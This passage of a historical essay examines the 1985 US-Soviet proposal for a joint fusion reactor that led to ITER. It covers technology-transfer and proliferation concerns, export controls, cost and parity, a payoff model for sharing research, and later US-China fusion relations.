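Hydrogen bombs and fusion reactors both get energy from heavy forms of hydrogen. In the weeks before the Geneva summit, some officials in Washington feared that a joint reactor would help the Soviet armed forces, or even reveal SDI secrets. Their concern was reasonable for some of the equipment. But the plasma in a tokamak is very different from the fuel in an exploding weapon, and most of the surviving written objections from 1985 were about other things.

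### What the opponents said

The main source for the fear about SDI is Charles Newstead, the State Department physicist who remembered shouting matches in the White House Situation Room. According to ITER, officials considered no other place safe enough for meetings on the Soviet offer. Newstead recalled that reluctant officials thought accepting Gorbachev's proposal meant "giving the Russians the secret of 'Star Wars'", and said he once had to end an argument by pointing out that he had a doctorate in physics and his opponents did not. William Martin of the NSC staff also remembered, in his 2012 letter, that some people in government had expected the project to be militarily useful to the Soviets. In the passages ITER quotes, neither man names the opponents or explains which secrets they had in mind.

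Velikhov told Petrov that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Assistant Secretary Richard Perle were totally against the initiative. He also recalled a question, apparently from Perle: "What do we need your nuclear fusion for?" That question is about what the United States would gain from the project, not about secrets it might lose.

The known papers of 1985 include no Pentagon statement against the reactor. Weinberger's only connection with the dispute in them is that he received a blind copy of Keyworth's memo of 14 November, as did Casey, Herrington and Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff. That memo, in the Reagan Library, contains the strongest objection in these papers. But Keyworth worried about scientists' support for SDI, not about a leak of SDI secrets, and he named no technology that the Soviets would gain from a tokamak.

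In the released pages of the CIA file on the proposal, Casey and Nall dealt only with the telephone calls about Shevardnadze's offer, and neither recorded an opinion of the reactor. The agency has withheld one page, which could contain an assessment.

The 1983 interagency review, in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, is a better guide to what the intelligence agencies thought. They proposed limiting exchanges to theory and data analysis, to keep Soviet visitors from learning from American equipment and diagnostics, the instruments that measure a plasma. A jointly built prototype would have gone far beyond that limit. The Defense Department, however, made no recommendation on whether to renew the agreement, passing up a formal opportunity to object to fusion exchanges two years before Geneva.

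Velikhov's account of Weinberger is still plausible, because a full prototype was a much larger step than a few visits and Weinberger was so protective of SDI. In June 1986 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Paul Nitze, the administration's senior arms control adviser, that Weinberger's mind could sometimes be changed, but not on SDI. Nitze, who reported the conversation to Shultz, also recorded in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* (1986) that the White House was then drafting a letter to Gorbachev that would have let each side observe the other's missile defence tests. He doubted that Americans wanted to give the Soviets an unlimited right to see what was going on in American laboratories. Even so, Reagan was considering far more direct access to SDI than anyone could have gained through a tokamak.

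### Why a tokamak teaches little about a bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat its fusion fuel, which burns before it can fly apart. Its designers must understand how matter behaves at enormous density and how radiation carries energy through it. Tokamak physicists study a gas with about 250,000 times fewer particles per cubic centimetre than air.

At the threshold for net energy, n × t ≈ 10¹⁴ seconds per cubic centimetre, a tokamak has to hold its heat for about a second. Frozen deuterium and tritium contain roughly 5 × 10²² nuclei per cubic centimetre. If a laser compresses that fuel a thousandfold, the density rises to 5 × 10²⁵ and the required time falls to

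t ≈ 10¹⁴ ÷ (5 × 10²⁵) = 2 × 10⁻¹² seconds,

or two trillionths of a second. Real laser targets need a wider margin than this rule suggests, but the compressed fuel is still some 500 billion times denser than the plasma in a tokamak.

The two kinds of research therefore deal with different problems. Tokamak physicists try to stop heat from leaking out over seconds or minutes, keep a large electric current stable and protect the wall of the machine. Weapon designers need fuel to burn almost instantly, without a magnetic field to hold it. A good model of turbulence in a tokamak does not predict how a capsule of fuel will implode. A tokamak also cannot explode like a bomb. ITER's plasma will contain less than a gram of fuel at any moment, and the reaction will stop if the plasma touches the wall and cools.

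Inertial confinement is much closer to weapons work than magnetic fusion is because it recreates, on a tiny scale, some of the conditions inside a thermonuclear weapon. The National Academies' *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) has a chapter on the resulting risks, especially "vertical" proliferation, in which a country that already has nuclear weapons builds more or better ones. Robert Goldston and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University also treated knowledge from inertial research as a vertical risk in *Safeguard Requirements for Fusion Power Plants*. Inspectors cannot weigh and seal knowledge of how fuel burns as they can a container of plutonium.

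The US government managed magnetic and inertial fusion separately, and the House and Senate Armed Services Committees oversaw inertial research. *Starpower*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1987 study of fusion energy for the House science committee, left out inertial confinement and noted that the Armed Services Committees were responsible for it. If inertial confinement had been the only promising route to fusion power, the Pentagon would have had a much stronger case in 1985.

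### Where the equipment overlapped

Critics of the reactor could make a better argument about its components, because large tokamaks need particle beams, microwave tubes, superconducting magnets and fast computers, all of which have military uses.

Particle beams were the closest link with SDI. Many tokamaks heat their plasma by firing fast atoms into it. Engineers first accelerate ions, then neutralise them so that the machine's magnetic field does not deflect the beam. SDI researchers were studying a weapon that would also neutralise its beam, because the Earth's magnetic field bends the path of charged particles. Both groups wanted strong sources of negative hydrogen ions, whose loosely attached extra electron makes them easy to neutralise at high energy. Their other requirements were very different, since a heating beam has to deliver a lot of power over a few metres, while a beam weapon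 would have to stay narrow across hundreds of kilometres of space.

The Soviet Union had led much of this work. According to the Department of Energy's 1983 assessment, held in the Reagan Library, Soviet physicists had developed the negative-ion source that became standard in American accelerators. They had also done the original research on the radio-frequency quadrupole, a device that focuses and accelerates ions at the start of an accelerator. Los Alamos National Laboratory developed the device fully for a proposed $200 million facility for testing fusion materials. In 1989 the laboratory launched an accelerator of this type, which drew on the Soviet research, on a rocket as an experiment for SDI, the American missile defence programme.

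Soviet scientists also pioneered gyrotrons, vacuum tubes that produce powerful microwaves from electrons spiralling in a magnetic field. Tokamaks use the microwaves to heat plasma, and armed forces are interested in high-power microwaves for radar and for weapons that damage electronics. The Soviets also built the first tokamak with superconducting magnets. These magnets carry very large currents without electrical resistance, so they are useful in accelerators and in some designs for ship propulsion. A National Research Council committee that held a workshop on fusion cooperation in December 1983 listed superconducting magnets and radio-frequency heating among its Soviet topics.

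The Americans had the most to lose in computing. The Department of Energy considered limited computing power one of the main weaknesses of the Soviet programme, and thought this limit had pushed Soviet theorists to find mathematical methods that Americans had overlooked. A computer that can simulate a plasma can also simulate a warhead or an aircraft, so exporting one for a joint reactor would have helped the Soviet military generally. But physicists could share the results of a simulation without exporting the computer.

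SDI also had urgent problems that fusion research could not solve, such as producing crystals for its infrared sensors. In June 1986 James Wade, an assistant secretary of defense, told Nitze that manufacturers could use only 1 percent of the crystals they made, and that at that rate the crystals would cost $35 billion over five years. The Soviets would have learned nothing about making these crystals from helping to build a tokamak.

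### Tritium

Tritium is a more direct link between reactors and weapons. Weapon designers use small amounts of it, mixed with deuterium, to "boost" a fission bomb. The two gases fuse during the explosion and release neutrons, which split more of the bomb's uranium or plutonium.

A reactor burns surprisingly little tritium. One of ITER's planned pulses would produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds, which is

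500 × 10⁶ watts × 400 seconds = 2 × 10¹¹ joules.

Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, and uses up one tritium nucleus. The pulse therefore needs about 7.1 × 10²² reactions. A tritium atom weighs 5.0 × 10⁻²⁴ grams, so the total is

7.1 × 10²² × 5.0 × 10⁻²⁴ grams ≈ 0.36 grams.

ITER will need far more tritium than that on site, and its planners have worked with a limit of a few kilograms. Three kilograms is as much as the machine would burn in more than 8,000 such pulses. But most of the injected gas leaves the plasma unburned. If 1 percent burns, the machine has to handle 36 grams in each pulse, and the plant has to recover, purify and store the rest.

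Accounting for the tritium matters because a boosted warhead contains only a few grams, according to public estimates. A 1 percent measurement error on three kilograms is 30 grams, enough for several warheads. Tritium is also hard to track because it decays with a half-life of 12.3 years, which removes about 160 grams a year from a three-kilogram stock, and because some of it soaks into the machine's walls and dust. A thief could try to hide the loss of a few grams among these other losses.

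Tritium cannot replace the plutonium or uranium in a bomb, and the Soviet Union already made its own for a very large arsenal, so it had no need to steal any from a joint reactor. Tritium would be more useful to a country that had a simple fission weapon and wanted a smaller or more powerful one, which is why Goldston and Glaser count it among the vertical risks.

The IAEA measures and inspects countries' uranium, plutonium and thorium to check that they are not diverting it to weapons, but these safeguards do not cover tritium. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (Hua, Desai and colleagues, 2022) points out that governments deliberately left tritium out when they strengthened the inspection rules in 1997, although it was already common in weapons. Countries instead control it through export licences for goods with both civilian and military uses.

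### Neutrons and safeguards

Fusion neutrons could also help a country make its first bomb. When natural uranium absorbs neutrons, some of it turns into plutonium, and thorium turns into uranium-233. Either product can fuel a fission weapon. Fusion reactors don't need uranium or thorium to run, but an operator could put some around the plasma.

The Soviet fusion programme was openly interested in breeding fuel this way. The Department of Energy believed in 1983 that the programme's practical aim, to the extent it had one, was a hybrid reactor, in which fusion supports conventional nuclear power. Edward Teller, the American weapon designer, told Nitze in 1986 that Soviet scientists had thought a great deal about hybrids, including some of Sakharov's ideas from about twenty years earlier. Teller also favoured a hybrid because he expected a pure fusion reactor to be too expensive to make safe.

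Hua and colleagues cite an estimate that one megawatt of deuterium–tritium fusion, sustained for a year, could produce 2.85 kilograms of plutonium. An ITER pulse of 500 megawatts for 400 seconds is only 0.0063 megawatt-years, so it could produce about 18 grams. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, is 8 kilograms, or about 440 full ITER pulses. ITER's operators would also have to rebuild the inside of the machine to hold uranium, and would need a chemical plant to extract the plutonium.

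A commercial power plant is a more serious concern because it would run almost continuously. For a plant with 2,500 megawatts of thermal power, Hua and colleagues report a maximum of 20 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233 a week, which is two and a half significant quantities. They took that figure from the work of Glaser and Goldston, who set out the standard analysis of the problem. Glaser and Goldston (2012), in *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, considered three ways a country might misuse fusion. Hua and colleagues then examined how other countries could notice:

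| Kind of misuse | What the country would do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Clandestine production | Build a secret fusion machine; a very small one might make 3.5 kilograms of plutonium a year | Large power lines, cooling equipment and shielding, and traces of tritium or uranium outside the site |
| Covert production | Hide uranium or thorium in the blanket or coolant of a declared plant | Visual inspection, environmental samples, and detectors at the entrances |
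| Breakout | Openly convert a declared plant to make weapons material | The country would not be hiding it, so the issue is whether others can respond in time |

A secret fusion plant would be a poor way to make plutonium for weapons. The smallest machine in the analysis would draw 40 megawatts of electricity to produce 1.8 megawatts of fusion power, and would need more than two years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Even small tritium leaks would be detectable. When Princeton ran a tokamak on tritium in the 1990s, the highest tritium level in surface water on the site rose from 789 picocuries per litre in 1995 to 2,472 in 1997. That was far below the American drinking water limit of 20,000, but monitoring easily detected it.

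Experts disagree more about covert production at a declared plant. Hua and colleagues call it practically impossible at a regulated facility. To produce the maximum amount, an operator would have to bring in around 500 tonnes of uranium or thorium, and an inspector could detect it in seconds or minutes because a fusion plant has no legitimate reason to contain any. They conclude that fusion should remain outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that governments should rely on export controls. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, worked for Helion Energy, a fusion company that would have to comply with any new inspections.

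Their argument depends on an inspector being present. The IAEA has no automatic right to search a fusion plant, because the lists that define nuclear equipment under the treaty explicitly exclude fusion reactors. The United States told the United Nations in May 1968 that the treaty would not affect controlled fusion. Detection might also be harder than the 500-tonne figure suggests, because a country that wanted one bomb would not need to run the plant at maximum output. According to *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024), Franceschini and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that a fusion plant could in theory make a bomb's worth of material faster than a fission reactor and from far less uranium or thorium. The product would also be less radioactive and easier to handle.

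Glaser and Goldston's position is more convincing. They found that fusion can pose a much lower proliferation risk than fission if designers build the plant to accommodate safeguards. In their other paper, they concluded that fusion needs safeguards to be highly attractive on non-proliferation grounds. In *Fusion and Nonproliferation*, Englert (2025) also calls for designers to include safeguards from the start and for governments to clarify the legal status of fusion plants. The problem has not been urgent because countries seeking a bomb can use proven fission technology, but it will become more important if fusion plants spread.

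Regular inspections would deter most covert production, but they could only warn of a breakout, not prevent it. A fusion plant has one advantage here over a fission reactor, which makes plutonium in normal operation. A country that converted a fusion plant would start with no weapons material, and would have to install the uranium, irradiate it and extract the plutonium while others were watching.

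None of this was a reason to keep the Soviet Union out in 1985, because the Soviets had been making plutonium for weapons since the 1940s. This mattered more for partners without nuclear weapons, and ITER's members included a non-proliferation article in their 2006 treaty.

### How the White House answered

The White House responded to the technology transfer objection in the fact sheet it issued with the joint statement. It argued that scientists in many countries already understood the basic principles of fusion devices, and that several countries, including the Soviet Union, had designed and operated advanced ones. It also promised "strict adherence" to COCOM guidelines, so that the project would not transfer sensitive technology with military potential.

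The first argument was sound on the physics, since American tokamaks were based on a Soviet invention and both sides had been publishing for almost thirty years. But the Soviet Union might still have gained useful production methods from Western suppliers. The promise about COCOM was meant to address that risk.

COCOM was an informal arrangement among the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial products with military uses. Each government enforced the rules through its own export licences. A Western physicist could discuss published results on plasma heating with a Soviet colleague, but a company would need a licence to ship a listed computer to Moscow. COCOM was especially useful for a project with several partners. Japan and nearly all the countries in the European fusion programme were members, so the Soviets could not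 easily get from them what the United States refused to sell.

American officials also had their own checks. In its memo of 1 November, now in the Reagan Library, the State Department noted that a senior group on technology transfer had agreed that agencies would review every new scientific initiative with the Soviets. William Schneider, the under secretary of state who chaired the group, was responsible for making sure they did. Keyworth had little faith in such committees. He thought each protected its own territory and set no scientific priorities.

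The promise was easy to make in Geneva because the leaders had not agreed to build anything. Keeping it would have been much harder while engineers from both blocs designed and assembled a reactor. The White House fact sheet also left Keyworth's main objections unanswered. Export controls could not stop the project from dividing scientists over SDI, and they did not reduce the project's cost.

Export restrictions still applied to the project after the Cold War. COCOM's members dissolved it in 1994, but ITER later had its own Export Control Group. According to Degitz, its head was Michael Roberts, who had led the American side of the fusion talks in Moscow in 1985. Hua and colleagues note that export rules still apply to ITER because each member is entitled to use technology from the others.

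### Separable, but not harmless

Magnetic fusion always had military value. Some of its equipment was useful to armed forces, its fuel could improve a fission weapon, and its neutrons could make plutonium. The two sides could cooperate because they could share most of the research while withholding these things.

The Soviets did this themselves with an experiment on compact toroids, ring-shaped plasmas that might allow smaller and cheaper reactors. In 1983 the Department of Energy reported that the apparatus was apparently in a classified area, which Americans could not enter. But the Soviet scientists gave American visitors full access to their laboratory notebooks, experimental techniques and raw data. The Soviets could keep whatever else was in the building secret and still have a useful exchange about the plasma.

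The Americans set similar limits when they left out inertial confinement, narrowed the exchanges in 1981 and kept hardware under export control. These restrictions were imperfect, and officials had reason to worry that Soviet visitors would learn from American equipment. But both countries mainly wanted to learn how to keep a thin, hot gas stable for long enough to produce power, and that knowledge would not have given either of them a better bomb.

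## Cost, parity and the distance from a power plant

In 1985 fusion scientists did not expect anyone to sell fusion power for decades, and they wanted a machine that would cost far more than any they had built. Both made it easier for governments to share results. Forty years later, investors have put billions of dollars into fusion companies, and American and Chinese physicists who used to run experiments together have much less contact. This change is a rough test of how much the earlier cooperation depended on fusion being decades from the market.

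### No product to protect

Nine months before the Geneva summit, American officials gave up their goal of a working reactor by 2000. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) explained that the energy situation had improved since the 1970s and that there seemed to be "no premium on early deployment". Alvin Trivelpiece, who would soon help move the Soviet offer through the government, signed the preface. In 1984 the department had told Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away (Rowberg, *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, 2000). The Office of Technology Assessment was slightly more optimistic in 1987, estimating that a prototype commercial reactor would take at least three more decades and that fusion was unlikely to supply much American electricity before the middle of the twenty-first century.

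Companies had therefore invested almost nothing. Most of those involved advised the government or worked as subcontractors to its laboratories. Only one major experiment ran largely on private money, a ring-shaped machine at GA Technologies in San Diego.

In 1984, a National Research Council committee argued that because fusion power plants were at least a few decades off, countries could work together for ten or twenty years without much harm to their industries' chances in a later market. As that market approached, they could protect their commercial interests through "an orderly disengagement". The committee also saw no race towards a defined fusion goal comparable to the earlier race to the Moon or the one then under way to build a supercomputer of a given speed.

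The committee found some commercial anxiety in the United States, but it was about Japan, and the obstacle to working with the Soviet Union was political. Soviet companies sold few advanced products in Western markets, so American manufacturers would probably have had little to fear from them even if fusion had been closer to deployment. China is a very different competitor, which limits what the Soviet case can show about how distance from deployment affects cooperation.

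### The price of the next machine

The Office of Technology Assessment published these budgets for magnetic fusion, in millions of dollars at each year's prices and exchange rates:

| Year | United States | European Community | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 350 | 264 | 230 |
| 1981 | 394 | 254 | 277 |
| 1982 | 451 | 297 | 289 |
| 1983 | 461 | 300 | 291 |
| 1984 | 468 | 298 | 251 |
| 1985 | 430 | 245 | 271 |
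| 1986 | 362 | 338 | 381 |

American spending fell by 23 percent between 1984 and 1986. Adjusted for inflation, it had been falling since 1977, and by 1987 it was less than half its peak. The table exaggerates the American lead in the early 1980s because the dollar was strong. The European budget appears to drop by 18 percent in 1985, for example, but it did not change in Europe's own currency unit. The office also divided each budget by the average local industrial wage. By that measure, the 1985 budgets could pay for about 29,000 person-years of work in Europe, 21,600 in the United States and 19,100 in Japan.

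Estimates for the next machine had ranged from $1.5 billion in the INTOR study to $3.5 billion for the programme that Keyworth opposed. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times put construction at $4 billion to $7 billion over five to seven years. By comparison, Congress had authorised $215 million in 1975 for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, then the largest project in the American programme.

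Construction would have averaged about $570 million a year at $4 billion over seven years, or $1.4 billion a year at $7 billion over five. The entire American magnetic fusion budget for 1987 was about $340 million. Even a quarter share would have cost between $140 million and $350 million a year, so the United States would have had to raise its fusion budget or give up much of its research at home.

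The United States could have afforded to build the machine alone. The federal government spent $34.7 billion on defence research and development in 1985, about 80 times what it spent on magnetic fusion. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 had called for a "$20 billion, 20 year" crash programme, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, but Congress never appropriated the money. By 1987 officials were telling Congress that a solo effort was too expensive, as Porro reported in *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, U.S. Told*.

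Europe and Japan needed partners less. Davidson, Hazeltine and colleagues (1990), in *Comparative Assessment of World Research Efforts on Magnetic Confinement Fusion*, judged that each could pay for its own engineering test reactor. They expected the Europeans to approve one around 1995 if ITER had not moved into construction by then.

High cost gave governments a reason to share the expense, but did not make them do so. The governments participating in INTOR had faced much the same cost since 1979 and had declined to build anything.

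### How equal the programmes were

Velikhov had good reason to say that Soviet scientists could work on equal terms with anyone in fusion, since every major programme was by then building a type of machine that Soviet physicists had invented. The National Research Council committee also called the Soviet programme comparable to the other three, although the committee had not examined it.

Davidson and his five co-authors did examine it. They were American fusion researchers writing for a centre that assessed foreign science for the US government. They called the four programmes roughly comparable overall but found the Soviet one the weakest in most areas. These are some of their rankings for 1990, where 1 is the best and equal numbers are ties:

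| Area | United States | Western Europe | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tokamaks | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Microwave heating of electrons | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Liquid-metal blankets | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Heating with neutral beams | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Magnets | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Industrial capability | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The Soviet Union struggled to get its largest tokamak, T-15, to work. T-15 was the first large tokamak with superconducting niobium-tin coils, which Soviet engineers had managed to make. It was due to start in 1983 but didn't produce its first plasma until December 1988. Even then, the cooling system could only bring the coils down to about 11 degrees above absolute zero, which was too warm for them to superconduct. The design called for 4.5 degrees. The institute that had made the coils had to rebuild the compressors, which Soviet industry had supplied. Davidson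 and colleagues doubted that the Soviet Union could build the next machine by itself.

American scientists could still learn from the Soviets. On the T-10 tokamak in Moscow, physicists had used microwaves from 11 gyrotrons to heat electrons to around 100 million degrees. The experiments they planned for T-15 had no close equivalent elsewhere. The Soviet theory community was about 65 percent the size of the American one, and its best members were exceptional. The Soviets could gain from Western computing, precision manufacturing and measuring instruments, and they encouraged American instrument specialists to make long visits.

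Velikhov also had a practical reason to want a joint machine. According to ITER, he told an interviewer in 2005 that during INTOR he had realised foreign interest could help the programme he led, and that he "made use of this situation".

The United States and the Soviet Union were therefore equal in physics but not in engineering. The rankings date from 1990, and the Soviet position may have been somewhat better in 1985, before the worst of the trouble with T-15. But the Soviet Union had already lost its lead in tokamak experiments by the early 1980s. The exchange was worthwhile because the two sides had different strengths, and the Soviet Union needed the joint reactor more than the United States did.

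### A payoff example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how cost, parity and distance from deployment affect the decision to share. Two countries want to develop fusion, and the next machine costs $4 billion. The first to reach the market wins business worth $100 billion. If each builds its own machine, the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning and the follower 40 percent. If they build one together, each pays $2 billion and has an even chance. Both discount future money at 5 percent a year.

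The leader does better by sharing when

C/2 > (p − ½) × M × d,

where C is the cost of the machine, p is the leader's chance of winning if it works alone, M is the prize, and d is the present value of a dollar earned when fusion reaches the market. The left side is the money the leader saves, and the right side is the value of the advantage it gives up.

If the market is 40 years away, d is 0.14. The leader saves $2 billion and gives up an advantage worth $1.4 billion, so it should share. If the market is 10 years away, d is 0.61 and the advantage is worth $6.1 billion, so it should work alone. The table gives each country's expected gain, in billions of dollars at present value:

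| Years to market | Either country, if they share | Leader, if they work separately | Follower, if they work separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 20.6 |

The leader should share only when the market is more than about 33 years away. The follower always gains from sharing, which fits the Soviet Union's enthusiasm for a joint machine. Parity matters as much as distance. If the two countries have equal chances, the leader has no advantage to lose and should share even when the market is close. If the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning alone, it should share only when the market is more than 47 years away.

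These results depend on several assumptions. The example has a single winner, although several countries might sell fusion plants and others would benefit from buying the power. It assumes that sharing wipes out the leader's advantage and that a joint machine costs no more than a national one. If coordination raised the total to $6 billion, each country would save only $1 billion, and the leader would again need a market more than 47 years away. The example also leaves out military and diplomatic effects and treats sharing as all or nothing, although a government can publish its plasma physics and keep its manufacturing methods secret.

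The table also assumes that the leader can raise the full $4 billion. The American fusion programme could not do so in 1985, so the realistic alternative to a joint machine was a long delay or no machine. That made sharing more attractive than it appears in the table.

### When fusion came to look commercial

For most of the 2010s, American and Chinese fusion scientists behaved much as the example predicts for a distant prize. They ran joint experiments on EAST, a superconducting tokamak in the Chinese city of Hefei, and on DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion machine in the United States. Chinese engineers built hardware for DIII-D, and its operators gave scientists from EAST time to run their own experiments. In 2019 a joint team reported a way to break up the bursts of heat that can damage a tokamak's wall into smaller, more frequent ones. One of its leaders, Xu Guosheng, said that the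 two countries would "certainly" compete once fusion was ready for commercial use, but that this might be decades away and they would remain partners until then. His remarks are in the South China Morning Post's *What trade war?*

Investors then began to bet on a much earlier date. Annual private investment in fusion has exceeded public investment since 2021, according to figures cited by The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy. In late 2022 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California got more energy from a fuel pellet than their lasers had delivered to it. By the end of 2025, fusion companies had raised about $14 billion worldwide, including $7.6 billion raised by American firms, the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported. The best-funded American company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said its tokamak in Massachusetts would achieve net energy by 2027.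 The US government had planned to lead construction of a pilot plant but dropped the idea in October 2025 because companies were already moving towards one.

China relied more on the state. In the summer of 2025 the government and private investors put $2.1 billion into a new state-owned fusion company, about two and a half times the Department of Energy's annual fusion budget. In Hefei, the Institute of Plasma Physics was building a 100-acre site for developing and testing components, along with a tokamak called BEST, which it also expected to reach net energy within a few years. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory was building a large laser facility in Sichuan for inertial fusion. This kind of fusion is closer to weapons research, and the laboratory has kept its work secret.

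It is hard to say which country is ahead. Fusion Energy Base, an industry website, put fusion investment up to 2024 at $5.63 billion in the United States and $2.49 billion in China, but the two countries spent almost the same amount in 2024, Asia Times reported. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a Washington research group that wants the United States to compete harder, estimated in April 2026 that China had spent at least $6.5 billion on fusion infrastructure since the Livermore result. He told the conference that it was time to stop treating fusion "like a science project", according to Asia Times.

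American officials had meanwhile begun to withdraw from contact with China. In the summer of 2025, researchers heard that attending the IAEA's fusion conference in Chengdu that October could put their government funding at risk. Five people told The Wire China that the Department of Energy had discouraged American scientists from going, and Deccan Herald quoted a French physicist who saw no Americans there. The department helped organise a rival programme in Washington the same week. In November it moved fusion out of its office of science and into a new office. By the following April it was trying to reduce American reliance on Chinese fusion parts.

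China kept offering foreign scientists access to its fusion facilities. In November 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a partnership that would give this access to scientists from ten countries, including France, Germany and Britain. The United States and China both remained members of ITER.

### What China learned

Some Americans now regard the earlier cooperation as a mistake because it strengthened a competitor. China had only a small fusion programme when it joined ITER in 2003. Richard Pitts, a physicist at ITER, told reporters that China had learned a great deal from the project and was applying those lessons to its own machines. Scott Hsu, who used to coordinate fusion work at the Department of Energy, told The Wire China that American collaboration had provided many of the analysis tools Chinese scientists were using to design BEST, and that Americans had sat on its board.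 He also said that EAST was largely based on an American design that was never built.

He did not name that design, but it was probably the Tokamak Physics Experiment, a superconducting machine that the United States abandoned after Congress cut the fusion budget in 1995, as Rowberg describes. If so, China benefited from an idea that the United States had decided not to fund.

Cooperation does not explain all of China's progress. In 2025 a Shanghai company, Energy Singularity, described a magnet very similar to one that Commonwealth had written about the year before. Dennis Whyte, a co-founder of Commonwealth, said this took much more than copying, because the team had to organise suppliers and manufacture and test the magnet very quickly. Commonwealth had published its papers voluntarily. A company trying to protect its lead would not do that under the assumptions of the payoff example.

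The example treats sharing as a single decision, which leaves out an important drawback. Years of joint work can turn a weak partner into a strong rival by the time there is something to sell. ITER's rules make this more likely because they entitle members to use each other's technology. A government that joins such a project while the market is still far off should expect its partners to be better competitors later.

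### Why contact shrank

American and Chinese scientists lost contact as fusion began to look more commercial, but relations between their governments were also worsening. The Department of Energy did not respond to reporters' questions about the Chengdu conference, so its reasons are not on record.

The strongest evidence for the commercial explanation is that US–China fusion cooperation continued through the first years of hostility. In 2018 the White House tightened limits on nuclear technology exports to China, and a company backed by Bill Gates had to suspend plans for a new fission reactor there. American and Chinese fusion scientists were still working together in 2019, during a trade war. Similarly, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, US–Soviet work on breeder reactors, the area closest to industry, stopped while work on basic physics continued.

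The United States did not withdraw from everyone, which supports the political explanation. Scientists from Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany and Italy attended the Washington programme, and companies in several of those countries could become competitors. France, Germany and Britain also joined the new partnership with China, although they have fusion industries to protect. If the approach of a commercial market were enough to end cooperation, these countries should have pulled back too. Boycotting a whole scientific conference is also a poor way to protect commercial secrets, since speakers can choose what to present.

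Hostility and commercial prospects were probably both necessary causes. The joint experiments continued in 2019 despite the hostility, and the United States has kept working with its allies despite the commercial prospects. The expectation of a market gave American officials a reason to worry about what China might gain, and they worried far more about China than about Japan or Britain.

Comparisons with other fields would help show whether politics or commercial caution caused the decline. If American contact with Chinese astronomers and particle physicists fell as quickly over the same years, politics would explain most of it, because neither group has much to sell. Joint fusion papers would also help, since commercial caution should reduce work on magnets and materials sooner than work on plasma theory, while general hostility should reduce both. Another test would be whether visits resumed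 after a lasting improvement in US–China relations, provided fusion companies were still making progress.

Governments may also be reacting to a market that is still far away. John Holdren, a physicist and former science adviser to President Barack Obama, has worked on fusion for almost six decades and considers talk of commercial fusion power within 10 to 20 years greatly exaggerated. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy*, which he updated in January 2026, he warned that premature investment could delay success by locking developers into technical dead ends.

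Past forecasts support Holdren's caution. In its budget request for 1992, the U.S. Department of Energy aimed to have a demonstration plant running by about 2025, and no country has one. China's official schedule is not especially fast either. In March 2026 the chief fusion scientist of its state nuclear company gave target dates of about 2035 for an engineering test reactor and 2045 for a commercial demonstration. But officials must decide what to share based on what they expect, and many in Washington now expect fusion to be worth competing over. If Holdren is right, they are giving up the savings from joint research to protect a lead in a market that may not exist for decades.

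## How the joint work was organised

The sentence on fusion in the 1985 Geneva joint statement specified no partners, budget or site. Three years later, the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), through which European countries run their joint fusion programme, began designing a reactor together. Governments did not commit to building it until 2006. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, the United States had left the project and returned, and China, South Korea and India had joined.

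### From Reykjavik to a shared design

Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Their arms talks broke down over SDI, but both leaders still supported the fusion project. ITER dates the formation of the Quadripartite Initiative Committee, with members from all four parties, to that summit. Roberts told Degitz that the United States proposed the four-party effort by the end of 1986. The committee met at the IAEA in Vienna on 15 and 16 March 1987 and chose the name ITER, which stood for International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor and is also Latin for "the way".

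In October 1987 the four parties tentatively agreed on three years of joint design work near Munich. The Los Angeles Times reported that each would cover its own costs. The United States budgeted $8 million a year for the design and the same amount for supporting research, which together came to less than 5 percent of its magnetic fusion budget. The other parties planned to spend similar amounts. Construction would need a separate decision. When the design was finished, the parties could build the machine all together, in groups of two or three, alone, or not at all.

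From 1988 to 1990 the team worked under the IAEA, as the INTOR workshop had. In a joint statement in June 1990, the American and Soviet governments announced that the conceptual design would soon be complete (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They again looked forward to further cooperation without promising to build a reactor.

### Why four parties suited Washington

Adding Europe and Japan as partners cut the American share of the cost from a half to a quarter. With only the Soviet Union as a partner, the United States could have paid up to twice as much each year for its half as for its whole magnetic fusion programme.

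Europe and Japan also had the strongest industries for the work, while the Soviet Union had the weakest. In a two-country project, American companies would have had to make most of the advanced equipment, and each shipment to Soviet engineers would have raised the technology transfer problem again. With four parties, much of it could come from Europe and Japan, where most governments enforced the same COCOM rules.

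A multilateral project also had a diplomatic advantage. The Western governments had been planning their next machine together since the Versailles summit, and a bilateral deal between Washington and Moscow would have bypassed the others. Roberts saw the American proposal as a result of that planning. The other advantages are inferred from the circumstances, but they answer the main objections officials raised in 1985.

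### The Soviet collapse and the American exit

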